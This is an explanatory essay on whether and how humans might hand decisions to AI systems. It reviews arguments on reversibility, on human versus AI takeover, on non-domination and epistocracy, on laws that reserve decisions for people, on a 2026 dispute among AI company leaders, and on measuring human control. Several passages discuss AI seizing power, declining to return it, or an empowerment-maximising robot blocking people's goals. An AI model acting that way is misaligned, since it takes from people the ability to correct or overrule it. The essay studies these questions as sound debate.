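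Humans who keep power can hand it over later, but humans who have given it up can recover it only if the AI systems cooperate or are weak enough to overrule. Good systems would probably return power when asked, but a legal process for reclaiming it that depends on their cooperation would work only when people needed it least. It would still help with honest mistakes, such as when a well-meaning AI system had misjudged what people wanted.

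The systems might even return power without being asked. One forum analysis of what would follow a handover suggests they might do so if they decided the handover had been a mistake, found that they could not do the next task safely, or noticed misaligned values spreading among them. The analysis concludes that people should keep their own decision-making institutions in working order. A commenter replied that people would also have to keep practising difficult decisions, since they could lose the skill while still sounding competent when they reviewed AI proposals.

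A deeper problem is that people might use the power to undo good decisions. In an interview for Forethought, Adelstein and Fin Moorhouse discussed whether a handover should be reversible or whether humanity should "tie ourselves to the mast", like Odysseus, who had his sailors bind him so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Suppose the AI systems ordered expensive protections for digital minds and most humans objected. If humans could cancel the handover, they might do so then, and the moral error would return. An irreversible handover would prevent this, but it would also leave humans unable to stop a system that was wrong. A reversible handover is safer, but it gives up part of the advantage over merely taking advice.

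### Whether people could recognise moral progress

People trust a chess program because it wins, and even an amateur who can't follow its reasoning can see who won. Ethics has no comparable way to check whether an answer is right. Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, calls this the largest part of the challenge, since people generally can't verify answers to philosophical questions.

Population ethics shows how serious the disagreement could be. Suppose an AI system has to choose between two worlds. World A has 10 billion people with a welfare of 80 each, and World B has a trillion people with a welfare of 1 each. Totalism, which adds up everyone's welfare, favours World B:

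- World A: 10 billion × 80 = 800 billion
- World B: 1 trillion × 1 = 1 trillion

Critical-level theories count an extra life as an improvement only if its welfare is above some level. If that level is 5, each person contributes their welfare minus 5:

- World A: 10 billion × 75 = 750 billion
- World B: 1 trillion × (−4) = −4 trillion

If the system chose World B, totalists would call it moral progress, while critical-level theorists would consider it one of the worst decisions ever made. A survey of philosophers would not settle who was right, because philosophers hold both views. Bentham's Bulldog proposes that, if there are no moral facts, the AI systems should act like a parliament in which each theory has seats in proportion to the share of people who would accept it after ideal reflection. Even under this compromise, someone would have to decide how to compare a loss under one theory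 with a gain under another.

One possible reply is that developers could train AI systems with different standards of evidence and see whether they reach the same moral conclusions. If the systems were independent enough, their agreement would be informative, and relying on it would be much better than trusting a single system. But agreement would not prove that the systems are right or that humans would fare well. The systems might all conclude that each group should look after its own interests and cooperate only with those strong enough to matter, and humans would then be worse off even if the systems had reasoned flawlessly.

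Developers might also remove the conclusions that would make a handover worthwhile. According to Forethought's interview, people may select against moral reasoning whose results seem weird to them, and so lock in something mediocre. In 1700, an AI system that condemned slavery and called for votes for women might have looked defective to its makers. But a system with a real defect would also look defective, so people would need a way to tell the two apart. History suggests that they sometimes can, since many slaveholding societies eventually accepted arguments against slavery, though only after generations of debate.

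### Whether AI advice would be enough

People could instead keep making the decisions, with AI systems as advisers. Bentham's Bulldog supports this as a temporary stage but thinks that once AI judgement is better than human judgement, a human veto will mostly block good decisions, just as letting an amateur overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen would not improve his play.

Following an AI's advice compares best with a handover when everyone agrees on the goal. If a government wants to prevent a pandemic and an AI system knows how, an official who follows its advice gets nearly all the benefit of a handover and keeps the power to refuse. A handover would add more when people understand the advice but reject it because they don't want to make the sacrifices it requires. Bentham's Bulldog expects this to happen often, because people who come to believe that eating meat is wrong, or that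 they should give most of their money away, seldom change their behaviour. The reforms humans have not yet made are also likely to be the ones they most dislike.

This argument is strong, but it partly depends on confusing private habits with public decisions. People often vote for rules that they would not follow alone. In 2018, about 63% of Californian voters, most of whom ate meat, approved a ban on selling eggs and some meat from animals kept in very small spaces. A law spreads the cost and prevents anyone from gaining by ignoring it. Human decision-makers with good advisers might therefore fix more of their moral errors than their private conduct suggests, although digital minds without a vote would still depend on human goodwill.

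Getting and using advice also takes time. Grace and Young describe an argument that AI could speed up events until humans had almost no opportunity to make meaningful choices. They object that AI might not cause such rapid change, and that it might help people to participate faster. The forum analysis suggests that a handover could slow things down, perhaps within weeks. It argues that AI systems that cared about humanity would be frightened by the pace of change, and that they might succeed in slowing it where humans had failed, because they would be better at negotiating and rivals might find them easier to trust. It also acknowledges that events might instead speed up wildly.

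Urgency does not justify handing over every important decision. A computer may have to respond to a cyberattack in milliseconds, and people can let it do so under rules they revise every year. By contrast, nobody needs to decide this century what to do with a galaxy millions of light years away. Bentham's Bulldog argues that most of the value at stake lies in such distant resources. If the essay is right, the most important decisions are among those that leave people the most time to deliberate. An exception would be an early decision that determined later ones, such as which rules the first settlers of other star systems had to obey.

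### Whether a handover is inevitable

Bentham's Bulldog thinks that in the long run people will probably lose control of most important decisions whatever they do, because AI systems will be much more capable and those who rely on them will outcompete everyone else. On this view, people should ask which kind of handover to have. Kulveit and colleagues describe similar pressures but treat them as a danger to resist.

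The essay says that keeping humans in charge would require a very high level of coordination, but meeting the six conditions for a good handover would also require a great deal. Companies and states would have to delay until their systems passed the tests, accept limits on who could build AI, and perhaps join an international project. Rivals who can coordinate that well might also be able to keep humans in control. Without that coordination, competition will probably push them to hand over to whatever systems are available, and those systems may fail most of the conditions.

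Bentham's Bulldog could answer that people would have to coordinate a good handover only once, whereas they would have to maintain human control forever. That advantage is real, but it supports preparing for a handover more than hurrying one, since a handover could be inevitable over a million years and still avoidable for the next hundred. The essay discusses whether to hand over control but doesn't settle when to do so.

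### Whether a human takeover would be worse

People who reject a handover might still end up with something worse than AI rule. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), which its author calls a rough research note, compares AI systems seizing power with a person or small group using AI to seize it.

Evolution and everyday life often reward selfishness, while developers reward AI systems for appearing kind and honest and can monitor them much more closely than parents can monitor a child. The note therefore expects the average AI system to live up to human moral standards better than the average person.

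But neither the average person nor the average AI system would seize power. Suppose we score moral character from 0 to 100. People average 50, with a standard deviation of 10, while AI systems average 60 but vary much more, with a standard deviation of 30. If both sets of scores follow bell curves and only those scoring below 30 would seize power, the people who did so would average about 26 and the AI systems about 14. AI could be better than people on average and still be worse in a takeover, because our uncertainty about its values includes some very bad possibilities.

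The author then qualifies this model. Whether an AI system seizes power depends on how much it respects laws and people's freedom, as well as on what it ultimately wants. A takeover would show that developers had failed to teach it restraint, but they might still have succeeded in teaching it to care about human welfare. Humans who seize power are especially likely to be narcissistic or ruthless, and some might be sadistic or vengeful, which seems less likely in AI. The author leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one.

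The note's main weakness is that it extrapolates from the friendly chatbots of early 2025. It acknowledges that developers may increasingly train AI systems on automated tasks that reward success, and that drives such as wanting to finish a project on time could produce a future with little value. The conduct of Mythos 5 in the British test fits that worry better than it fits the picture of a kind and patient assistant. In the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, a commenter recalled that several people had previously judged human takeover probably better in expectation.

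The note compares two disasters, so even if it is right, it does not support choosing a voluntary handover to AI over ordinary democratic government. It does weaken the assumption that any human ruler would be better than any AI system, and it gives people who fear an AI takeover a reason to guard against human coups too.

### Whether a future outside human control must be bad

The last step of AI Impacts' argument is that if humans don't control the future, it "will be bad according to human values". As a claim without exceptions, this is false if AI systems could meet all six conditions. They might govern well for millions of years, and people might flourish even though they couldn't take power back. Someone who values human control for its own sake would still count its absence as a loss, but the results could otherwise be excellent.

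In a stranger counterexample from Christiano, people simulate the Earth on a computer until evolution produces another civilisation, then give that civilisation control of the real world. Its members would count as unaligned AI because they would not be trying to do what we want, but they might still love their children, make art and treat each other decently. Christiano calls the plan implausible as a way to build AI, but uses it to argue that at least some unaligned AI systems would be good successors to humanity.

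He defines a good successor as an AI system to which he would rather give control than accept a gamble with a 90% chance of building aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If extinction is worth 0 and a future with aligned AI is worth 1, the gamble is worth 0.9, so a good successor must achieve at least 90% of the value of success. Writing in 2018, he guessed that the prospect of unaligned AI flourishing on its own terms might recover a quarter of the expected value that people would lose by building it, but said that more thought could lower the figure to zero or raise it above 90%.

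These examples don't refute Grace and Young's version of the fifth step, that the future would "probably" be bad, because that claim depends on which AI systems are likely to gain control. It is usually defended on the grounds that value is fragile. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* reports the argument that an entity whose values were merely similar to ours would generally create a future with virtually no value. For example, a system that cared about pleasure but not variety might fill the universe with copies of a single happy moment. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* objects that people often assume the worst because they picture a paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. AI systems that learn from human writing may end up with less random values, although a system could know what humans care about without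 caring about it too.

But if value is very fragile, human control offers less protection than the fifth step implies. AI Impacts describes a utilitarian and a Christian who both work to reduce poverty today. With vastly more power, the utilitarian might replace humanity with efficient pleasure-producing systems, while the Christian might devote most resources to glorifying God, and each would regard the other's future as a catastrophe. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, likewise doubt that human preferences are the right standard for AI, since some humans are sociopaths and sadists. To call a future bad by human values, we have to specify which people's values we mean, and whether we mean their current values or the ones they would have after reflection.

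The fifth step is therefore much more plausible for AI systems that nobody has managed to shape or test than for the systems Bentham's Bulldog describes. People could still mistake one kind for the other. Christiano points out that an AI system may deserve moral concern and yet want a worthless future, just as a person can deserve medical care without deserving to be president. Developers may learn to build systems that are very good at seeming sympathetic, and anyone who then argued against giving those systems power might look like a moral monster.

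Christiano advises preferring aligned AI even if we knew how to build an unaligned system that was probably a good successor. People with aligned AI could still choose a handover later, after thinking about it for longer. He would keep the unaligned successor as a backup in case aligning AI proves too difficult.

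## Which decisions people have a claim to keep

Suppose AI systems came to make better decisions than people, and people had good evidence of it. A patient might gladly let a machine read an X-ray but object to a machine appointing the government, even if it appointed a good one. To defend that objection, the patient needs a reason that doesn't depend on humans making better decisions. Philosophers have offered several such reasons, which support leaving different decisions to people.

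### Freedom under a kind master

*Digital Domination* (2025) gives the example of a slave whose master is kind and never interferes. The slave can spend each day as they like, but only because the master allows it. If freedom just means that nobody interferes, the slave is free. Philosophers in the republican tradition (unrelated to the American party) reject this conclusion because they understand freedom as non-domination, which requires that nobody has the power to interfere in one's choices at will.

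Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies this idea to AI, using the philosopher Philip Pettit's definition of domination. A dominates B to the extent that A can interfere arbitrarily in choices B is in a position to make. A's power is arbitrary if A does not have to respect B's interests as B sees them. A tax interferes with people's choices, but it doesn't dominate them if they can challenge it and vote out the government that introduced it.

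Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets out Sparrow's argument in steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. People should want to be free.
2. If so, they should not want anything to dominate them.
3. A superintelligent AI would dominate them even if it were friendly, because it could interfere in their choices and they could not stop it.
4. People should therefore not want such an AI to exist, even a friendly one.

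Sparrow argues that a government must do more than listen to its citizens. They must also be able to check its power when it fails to convince them, in the last resort by overthrowing it. A friendly AI might ask people what they want and then do it, but nobody could overthrow a superintelligence. Even if the AI never wanted to harm people, that would not be enough, because it still could if it wanted to.

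Under Pettit's definition, having the power is enough for domination, even without a reason to use it. This makes domination much easier to establish than it was for Bales, who asked when AI systems would have a reason to actively dominate people.

Luck objects that the same argument would give people a reason to hope that God does not exist, since God could also interfere in their choices. He prefers to revise the first step to say that people should want to be free, but not so free that nothing could stop them for the right reasons. In his example, a humanity corrupted by luxury sets out to destroy every alien civilisation. One AI system cannot act against human interests and lets it happen, while another steps in. The second dominates humanity but produces the better future. He adds that parents have this kind of power over their children, who would lose care and intimacy without it.

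The alien example shows that other things can outweigh freedom, but not that preventing atrocities requires a power nobody can contest. Courts and police also stop people from harming others, and they can answer to voters. Parents' power over their children ends when the children grow up, and Luck does not claim that adults resemble children in this respect. He is also not confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of ruler.

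Another objection is that nobody has ever been free in Pettit's sense. The philosopher Thomas Simpson argued in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017) that a large enough group of citizens could always overpower any one citizen. But domination comes in degrees. A hostile crowd has to find members and agree on a plan, and other citizens can resist it, while a superintelligence might need no allies.

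The argument is about power, so it does not require people to make every decision themselves. If an AI system could overrule people at will, it would dominate them even while they made all the decisions. A central bank that sets interest rates does not dominate the country, because the country can change the bank's powers. On this view, people have a claim to keep the decisions that determine whether they can contest and reverse the others. These include who commands the army, who can shut down an AI system, and how to amend the constitution.

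### Rule by those who know best

Plato wanted philosophers to rule, and political theorists now call rule by the knowledgeable "epistocracy". The philosopher Jason Brennan defends a version of it in *Against Democracy* (2016). He argues that a defendant should not have to accept the verdict of jurors who ignored the evidence, and that citizens likewise should not have to accept the choices of an ignorant electorate. He considers giving more votes to people who pass a test of political knowledge. If AI systems knew far more than any voter, the same reasoning would seem to favour giving them power.

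David Estlund calls this kind of inference the "expert/boss fallacy", as Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, explains. Superior knowledge does not by itself confer a right to rule. A dietitian may know exactly what a neighbour should eat, but may not put a lock on the neighbour's fridge. The argument against rule by AI can be put in four steps:

1. Political decisions bind people who disagree with them, if necessary by force.
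2. This power needs a justification that the people under it could reasonably accept.
3. Superior knowledge is not such a justification, because people can reasonably disagree about who knows best and what a ruler should aim for.
4. An AI system therefore does not gain a right to rule by making better decisions.

AI casts doubt mainly on the third step. The political scientist Robert Dahl argued that no group of human guardians had ever shown the necessary knowledge and virtue. Rost points out that a superintelligent AI might have the knowledge, and we would then find out whether the objection was to guardians in general or only to human ones. An AI's good record on agreed goals, such as preventing floods, might satisfy almost everyone, but it would not settle how much a country should spend on flood defences rather than on schools.

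Joseph Raz's theory of authority helps identify which decisions people have a claim to keep. Raz holds that an authority is legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. Climbers who want to avoid avalanches can follow a mountain guide without understanding the guide's reasoning, provided they can check the guide's record. Rost notes that this works only while people can judge the results for themselves. Raz's theory supports giving AI systems authority over narrow questions with visible results, but gives much less support to AI rule over a whole society, where people might disagree for decades about whether a policy had worked.

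The philosopher John Danaher raised a similar worry about rule by algorithm in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). He argued that public decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in making them and understand the reasons for them. Even algorithms that aren't secret can prevent this, because they may be too complex for people to follow. Danaher doubted that either resisting such systems or adapting to them, for instance by having humans review their decisions, would fully solve the problem.

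Rost assesses a hypothetical superintelligence with limited governing powers against six conditions, including legitimacy, accountability and the ability of humans to correct it, and finds that it fails four. Better institutions might limit how far its powers spread and make the system more resilient. But Rost thinks new political theory would be needed to address the lack of reasons citizens could follow and the permanent imbalance of power. Failing one condition is enough to reject a proposal, though Rost acknowledges that today's central banks and courts don't perfectly meet all six either.

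### Whether votes matter only for their results

Brennan compares democracy to a hammer, which people should replace if they find a better tool. On this view, someone who lost the vote under AI rule would lose very little. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that an average American voter had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. Almost any noticeable improvement in healthcare or wages would be worth more to that voter than that chance.

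This is true of a single vote, but voters together can dismiss a government. Votes also express people's standing. If a government took the vote away from everyone with red hair but guaranteed that its policies would stay the same, red-haired people would still have a serious complaint.

But AI rule would take the vote from everyone, so it would not single out one group of humans for this insult. The political philosopher Thomas Christiano (not the AI researcher Paul Christiano) argues that institutions must treat people as equals in ways they can recognise, and leaving everyone equally powerless might partly meet that requirement. The better objection to AI rule is that people would lose the power to govern themselves and could not get it back.

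If a country voted to let AI systems write some of its laws and could reverse this at the next election, it would still be governing itself. A 2021 survey by IE University in Spain found that about half of Europeans supported replacing some members of parliament with AI.

### Digital minds as citizens

Pettit's definition of domination does not mention biology. If digital minds had interests and could make choices, humans who could delete or retrain them at will would dominate them, even if those humans treated them kindly. Sparrow finds "a profound tension between AI's freedom and our own". Reserving every political decision for humans would permanently disenfranchise such minds, which is objectionable for the same reason that AI rule over humans is.

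Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, would reject this comparison. *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying that "AIs are not conscious". If he is right, and only conscious beings can be wronged, then humans do not wrong AI systems by ruling them. But he might be wrong about present systems, or only about later ones.

Digital minds could deserve a vote without being entitled to rule. A trillion digital voters could dominate humans, just as humans could dominate them. One solution would be to require a majority in each group, much as most EU laws need the support of 55% of member states representing at least 65% of the population. Neither group could then impose its will on the other, but either could block urgent reforms. The arguments from freedom and democracy therefore support a human share in power more strongly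 than a human monopoly on it.

### Respect for the person judged

A third argument concerns individual cases, such as a judge sentencing someone to life in prison or an insurer refusing to pay for a life-saving treatment. Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that the person affected may have a right to a human decision even if an AI system would reach the same one:

1. Judges, doctors and others in similar roles have duties to the particular people they decide about.
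2. One of these is to show "recognition respect", which people deserve simply because they are human moral agents.
3. When the stakes are high, this requires someone who appreciates what the decision means for this person's life, endorses it and takes responsibility for it.
4. AI systems cannot do this, because they lack self-consciousness and do not share human vulnerability.
5. People therefore have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases.

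If a judge merely reads out a computer's conclusion, something is missing even when the sentence is correct, so the argument is not mainly about whom to blame for mistakes.

The fourth step depends on facts about AI that could change. Susienka adds that even an AI system able to take responsibility would lack the obligations that people have to each other. This claim is less convincing, because human judges acquire most of their duties to a defendant by taking the job, and a conscious AI system might acquire them the same way.

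The third step is demanding for humans too. A judge who sentences dozens of people in a morning may barely look at them, so a right to a human decision would be worth little unless the judge gave each case enough time and attention. Susienka also complains that AI systems judge people by statistics about others, such as those who live in the same area. But human judges rely on generalisations too, and an AI system that had read the whole case file might know more about the defendant than a hurried judge.

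Keeping human judges out of respect for defendants could also lead to more wrongful imprisonment. Suppose human judges wrongly imprisoned 3 in every 100 defendants and an AI system wrongly imprisoned 1. Among 10,000 defendants, human judges would wrongly imprison 200 more people. Few of them would think a more respectful hearing made up for being imprisoned by mistake. Susienka accepts that AI might sometimes be the best option overall, and that people who have experienced biased courts might prefer an AI judge.

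If defendants can choose an AI judge, each person can waive the right to a human one. The claims to freedom and self-government differ in this respect, because one citizen can't give up everyone else's power to remove the government.

Susienka also worries about what people would lose if they stopped making decisions themselves. A judge who has to impose a harsh sentence may start to ask whether the law is just, and juries have sometimes refused to convict people under laws they thought were wrong. If a court used AI to apply the law automatically, people would have fewer occasions to question the law. Asking a human to sign off on the AI's decisions might not help much, because people under pressure to be efficient may seldom overrule it.

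### Testing the word "all"

There are far too many decisions to reserve them all for people. If AI systems made a billion decisions a day and a person took one minute to check each, checking a day's decisions would take 16.7 million hours, or about 2.1 million people working eight-hour days. Reserving all *important* decisions is more realistic, but it requires a test of importance. Four possible criteria are whether a decision is irreversible, whether it is a matter of life and death, whether it coerces someone, and whether it sets the aims by which people judge other decisions.

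| Decision | Irreversible | Life and death | Coercive | Sets aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An implanted defibrillator shocks a patient's heart | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A speed camera system issues a fine | No | No | Yes | No |
| An insurer refuses to pay for life-saving treatment | Often | Yes | No | No |
| A court sends someone to prison | Partly | Rarely | Yes | No |
| A president orders a nuclear strike | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
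| A government sets a central bank's inflation target | No | No | No | Yes |

**Irreversibility** alone is too broad a criterion. Nobody can take back a letter once the recipient has read it, but few letters need a group's approval. Requiring that the consequences also be grave makes the criterion more useful, but it still leaves out most decisions about aims, because people can revise them.

Whether lives are at stake is a poor criterion for which decisions people have a claim to keep. An implanted defibrillator detects a dangerous heart rhythm and gives a shock within seconds. If a doctor had to approve each shock, patients would die waiting. People still decide whether to have the device and how to program it, and those decisions matter most to them. An autonomous weapon differs because its target has not agreed to anything and its purpose is to kill.

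**Coercion** is a better test of which decisions people have a claim to keep, because force makes political authority hard to justify. But a small fine is coercive too, and it may need only a clear rule and a person who hears appeals. People have a stronger claim to decide prison sentences, which are both coercive and grave.

The criterion of **setting aims** covers decisions that look harmless. An inflation target doesn't kill anyone, and a government can change it next year, but it guides every interest rate decision until then. This criterion fits the democratic argument best, because identifying the most competent person doesn't settle a disagreement about what a society should pursue.

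None of the four covers what the argument from non-domination protects. Giving an AI system command of the police may leave every aim unchanged, and the government can formally take the command back. That decision still belongs on the list because it affects whether people could reverse any of the others. A workable rule might therefore reserve for people the choice of aims and the power to take decisions back, and give individuals a right to a human decision before they are imprisoned or denied something vital. Machines could make the remaining decisions under rules set by people, which would allow a great deal of automation, including in some matters of life and death.

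### Rules that already reserve decisions for people

Existing laws protect individuals better than they protect collective choices. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for a human to intervene and contest the decision.

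The word "solely" could have made this right easy to avoid, but in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a change that would weaken the right by making clear that companies may use the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision.

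Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness or help judges. Companies must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. These duties do not yet apply. A bank could comply with them without having a person decide each credit application. The Act's preamble is stricter about courts, where a person must make the final decision.

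Governments have promised that humans will control the use of nuclear weapons, but they have not made treaties requiring it. In 2022, the United States committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use them. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their joint statement is narrower because it doesn't cover the information a leader relies on. A president who had ten minutes to respond to a warning from an AI system would make the final decision but might have little basis for doubting the warning.

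Countries disagree more about autonomous weapons. The UN Secretary-General asked for a binding treaty by 2026, and in December 2024, 166 countries voted for a United Nations resolution that called for further talks, but no treaty specifically on these weapons is in force. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but doesn't require a person to approve each attack. Agreement is difficult partly because ships already use automatic guns against incoming missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to choose each target.

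The rules on setting aims are older and rarely mention machines. The US Constitution requires members of the House of Representatives to be at least 25 and to have been citizens for seven years, which excludes AI systems, but it doesn't stop a member from voting however an AI system recommends.

### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, the leaders of several AI companies argued publicly about who should make decisions once AI becomes superintelligent. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover of society's future to AI a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). On 22 November, Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI" (The Straits Times, 2026, *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*).

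Three days later, the news site Axios published *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Mills, 2026), a report on Anthropic. People familiar with the company's internal discussions told Mills that some employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. The report said it was a common view at Anthropic that people should give up "some decision-making power", which critics called a slippery slope towards losing free will. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had often argued for human control, and that the company trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight. Dean Ball of OpenAI told Mills that the view was extremely common among people who work on AI safety, though not all of them welcome it.

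Mills also collected Amodei's earlier remarks. In February 2026, Amodei said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. That month he argued that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. But he had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

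Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He opposes AI governing society, but distinguished this from AI completing a particular task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he had mixed views on such tasks, since automation could save many lives but might have to slow down or stop in some areas to limit job losses. According to *阿莫迪否认主张把自由意志交给AI* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, he added that people may want to take part in some activities even where AI does better, so that they still understand and control what matters to them.

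He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Suleyman agreed with him on this point. In September, though, Suleyman had warned that the way Anthropic trains Claude could make AI impossible to control.

Axios's report and Amodei's denial can both be accurate, because Axios described what some employees think and Amodei described his own view. Axios stood by its story, and The Straits Times notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks. His appeal to self-determination resembles the argument from democratic authority, because it would apply even if AI governed more efficiently. Altman's stated position is similar, so the executives may disagree less about the principle than about who is living up to it.

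The journalist Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objects that nobody voted for companies to build machines that could replace people. This criticism applies to every company in the dispute. If people have a claim to set their society's aims, they should arguably decide whether to build such machines and how fast.

### What the companies' documents promise

The companies' published documents mostly cover control of AI systems, with less about who should govern. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude gives very high priority to not undermining legitimate human oversight during the current period of AI development. Claude may refuse tasks it finds unethical, but may not use deception or sabotage to resist correction. Anthropic expects to let AI systems act more independently as trust grows, but considers giving them irrevocable high-stakes power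 a much more serious step that calls for extreme caution.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, includes the principle that humanity should control how AI is used and how its behaviour is shaped. Microsoft went further in one respect by promising to put human control ahead of maximum capability, according to *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025). *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) calls the question of what kind of AI the world wants "probably the most important question of our time".

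These commitments would help against an AI system that tried to seize power. They offer less protection against a voluntary handover, since a model that never resists its operators would also accept any authority they chose to give it.

OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid customers to automate high-stakes decisions without human review in areas including credit, insurance, medicine, law enforcement and essential government services. Many of these decisions are tasks in Amodei's sense, but OpenAI treated them as too important to leave entirely to a machine.

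### When a task becomes government

Amodei's distinction is clear at the extremes. An AI system that parks a car is doing a task, and one that abolishes elections is governing. Lending money is harder to classify. Suppose a bank earns $1,000 on each loan that a customer repays and loses $10,000 on each default. If p is the probability of default, the bank profits on average when

(1 − p) × 1,000 > p × 10,000, or p < 9.1%.

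Now suppose society also values each successful loan at $500, because it helps someone start a business or buy a home. Lending would then be worthwhile whenever

(1 − p) × 1,500 > p × 10,000, or p < 13.0%.

People whose risk is between 9.1% and 13.0% get a loan under one aim but not the other. An AI system may estimate this risk better than any human, but people can't tell from its estimate which aim to choose. Susienka makes the same point about banks that would rather turn away reliable borrowers than risk lending to unreliable ones.

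Customers can leave one small bank that sets a stricter lending limit. But if nearly every bank uses the same AI system, that system's limit works much like a law, although no parliament passed it. Each loan would still be a separate task, and no single refusal would look like an act of government. A rule that only barred AI from holding public office would not prevent this.

Medical care raises both problems. A health service with a fixed budget must decide how much to spend on extending one patient's life when the same money could relieve many others' pain. An AI system that predicts how well each treatment will work is doing a task, while one that chooses how to weigh those patients against each other is setting public policy. Someone also has to tell a particular patient that the service will not pay. California requires a licensed physician or other qualified health professional to make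 the decision when a health insurer denies care as medically unnecessary. The law protects the patient's claim to a human decision, but it doesn't determine who sets the insurer's priorities.

Amodei's own 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, contains a difficult case. It suggests, as one possibility for a future economy, that AI systems might distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans, perhaps on the basis of human values. But deciding what to reward, and therefore who gets how much, is among the main things governments do. The AI systems would be carrying out a policy if people chose the principles and could change them, but they would be governing if they chose the principles themselves, even if each payment were a routine task.

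Writing software can cross the same line when the software is another AI system. Amodei accepts that this task may need limits and does not expect that Claude could safely build successive frontier models fully autonomously. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic's stock market filing reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. Most of that code may have nothing to do with a model's values, but a change to how Anthropic trains the next model could alter what millions of its copies aim for. Reviewers would therefore have to look for changes in aims as well as bugs.

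## How human control can be measured

A rule that people must keep the power to take decisions back is of little use unless someone can tell whether they still have that power. People can delegate many decisions and stay in control, so counting the decisions that AI systems make isn't enough to tell. Some researchers have proposed formulas for how much influence a person has over what happens. Others have studied what people do when they work with AI systems, and what they can still do without them.

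### Influence in bits

Most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even if they have no wine to open, because it adds to what they could do. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, use this example to introduce a measure that Polani and others had proposed in 2005. It treats the world as a communication channel. A person acts, and later perceives what has happened. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, meaning the most information that the person's actions could carry into what they later perceive. If A is the action and S is what the person perceives,

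empowerment = max [H(S) − H(S | A)].

H(S) is the uncertainty about the outcome before anyone knows the action, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. The maximum is over all the ways the person might choose between actions. The unit is the bit, the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin.

Suppose a drinks machine has four buttons, for tea, coffee, milk and water, and each button always delivers its drink. If someone presses a button at random, there are log₂ 4 = 2 bits of uncertainty about the drink. Knowing which button they pressed removes all of it, so the person's empowerment is 2 bits.

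Suppose the machine ignores the button half the time and serves orange juice, which it rates as healthier. Juice comes out with probability 1/2 and each of the other drinks with probability 1/8, so H(S) is still 2 bits. But for someone who knows which button was pressed, that drink and juice are equally likely, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. Empowerment falls to 2 − 1 = 1 bit.

If the machine ignores the button and always serves the drink it judges best, the person's empowerment is 0, even if they enjoy every drink and would report no complaints in a satisfaction survey. If the machine instead used the button as a clue to what the person would enjoy, the person would keep some influence, and empowerment would be above 0.

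Empowerment measures what people could do, whether or not they do it, so someone who has never touched the first machine still has 2 bits of empowerment. The measure therefore works for delegation too, since a government that leaves interest rates to a central bank doesn't lose influence merely by not using it. Only effects that people perceive count, so a button that changed something on the other side of the world would add nothing to a person's empowerment if they never found out.

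Empowerment takes no account of what people want. A machine with a thousand buttons for a thousand barely distinguishable strengths of tea would give almost 10 bits of empowerment, even to someone who doesn't want tea. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example in which this would mislead an AI system. A robot can let a person operate a board of seven switches that have nothing to do with the person's goals, or let the person pursue any one of four goals. A person given the board can flip one switch or do nothing at each of three steps, which makes 8³ = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. A person allowed to pursue the goals can reach one of the four at the first, second or third step, or reach none, which makes 13 histories, or about 3.7 bits. A robot that maximised empowerment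 would therefore offer the board and block all four goals.

### Goals that people can reach

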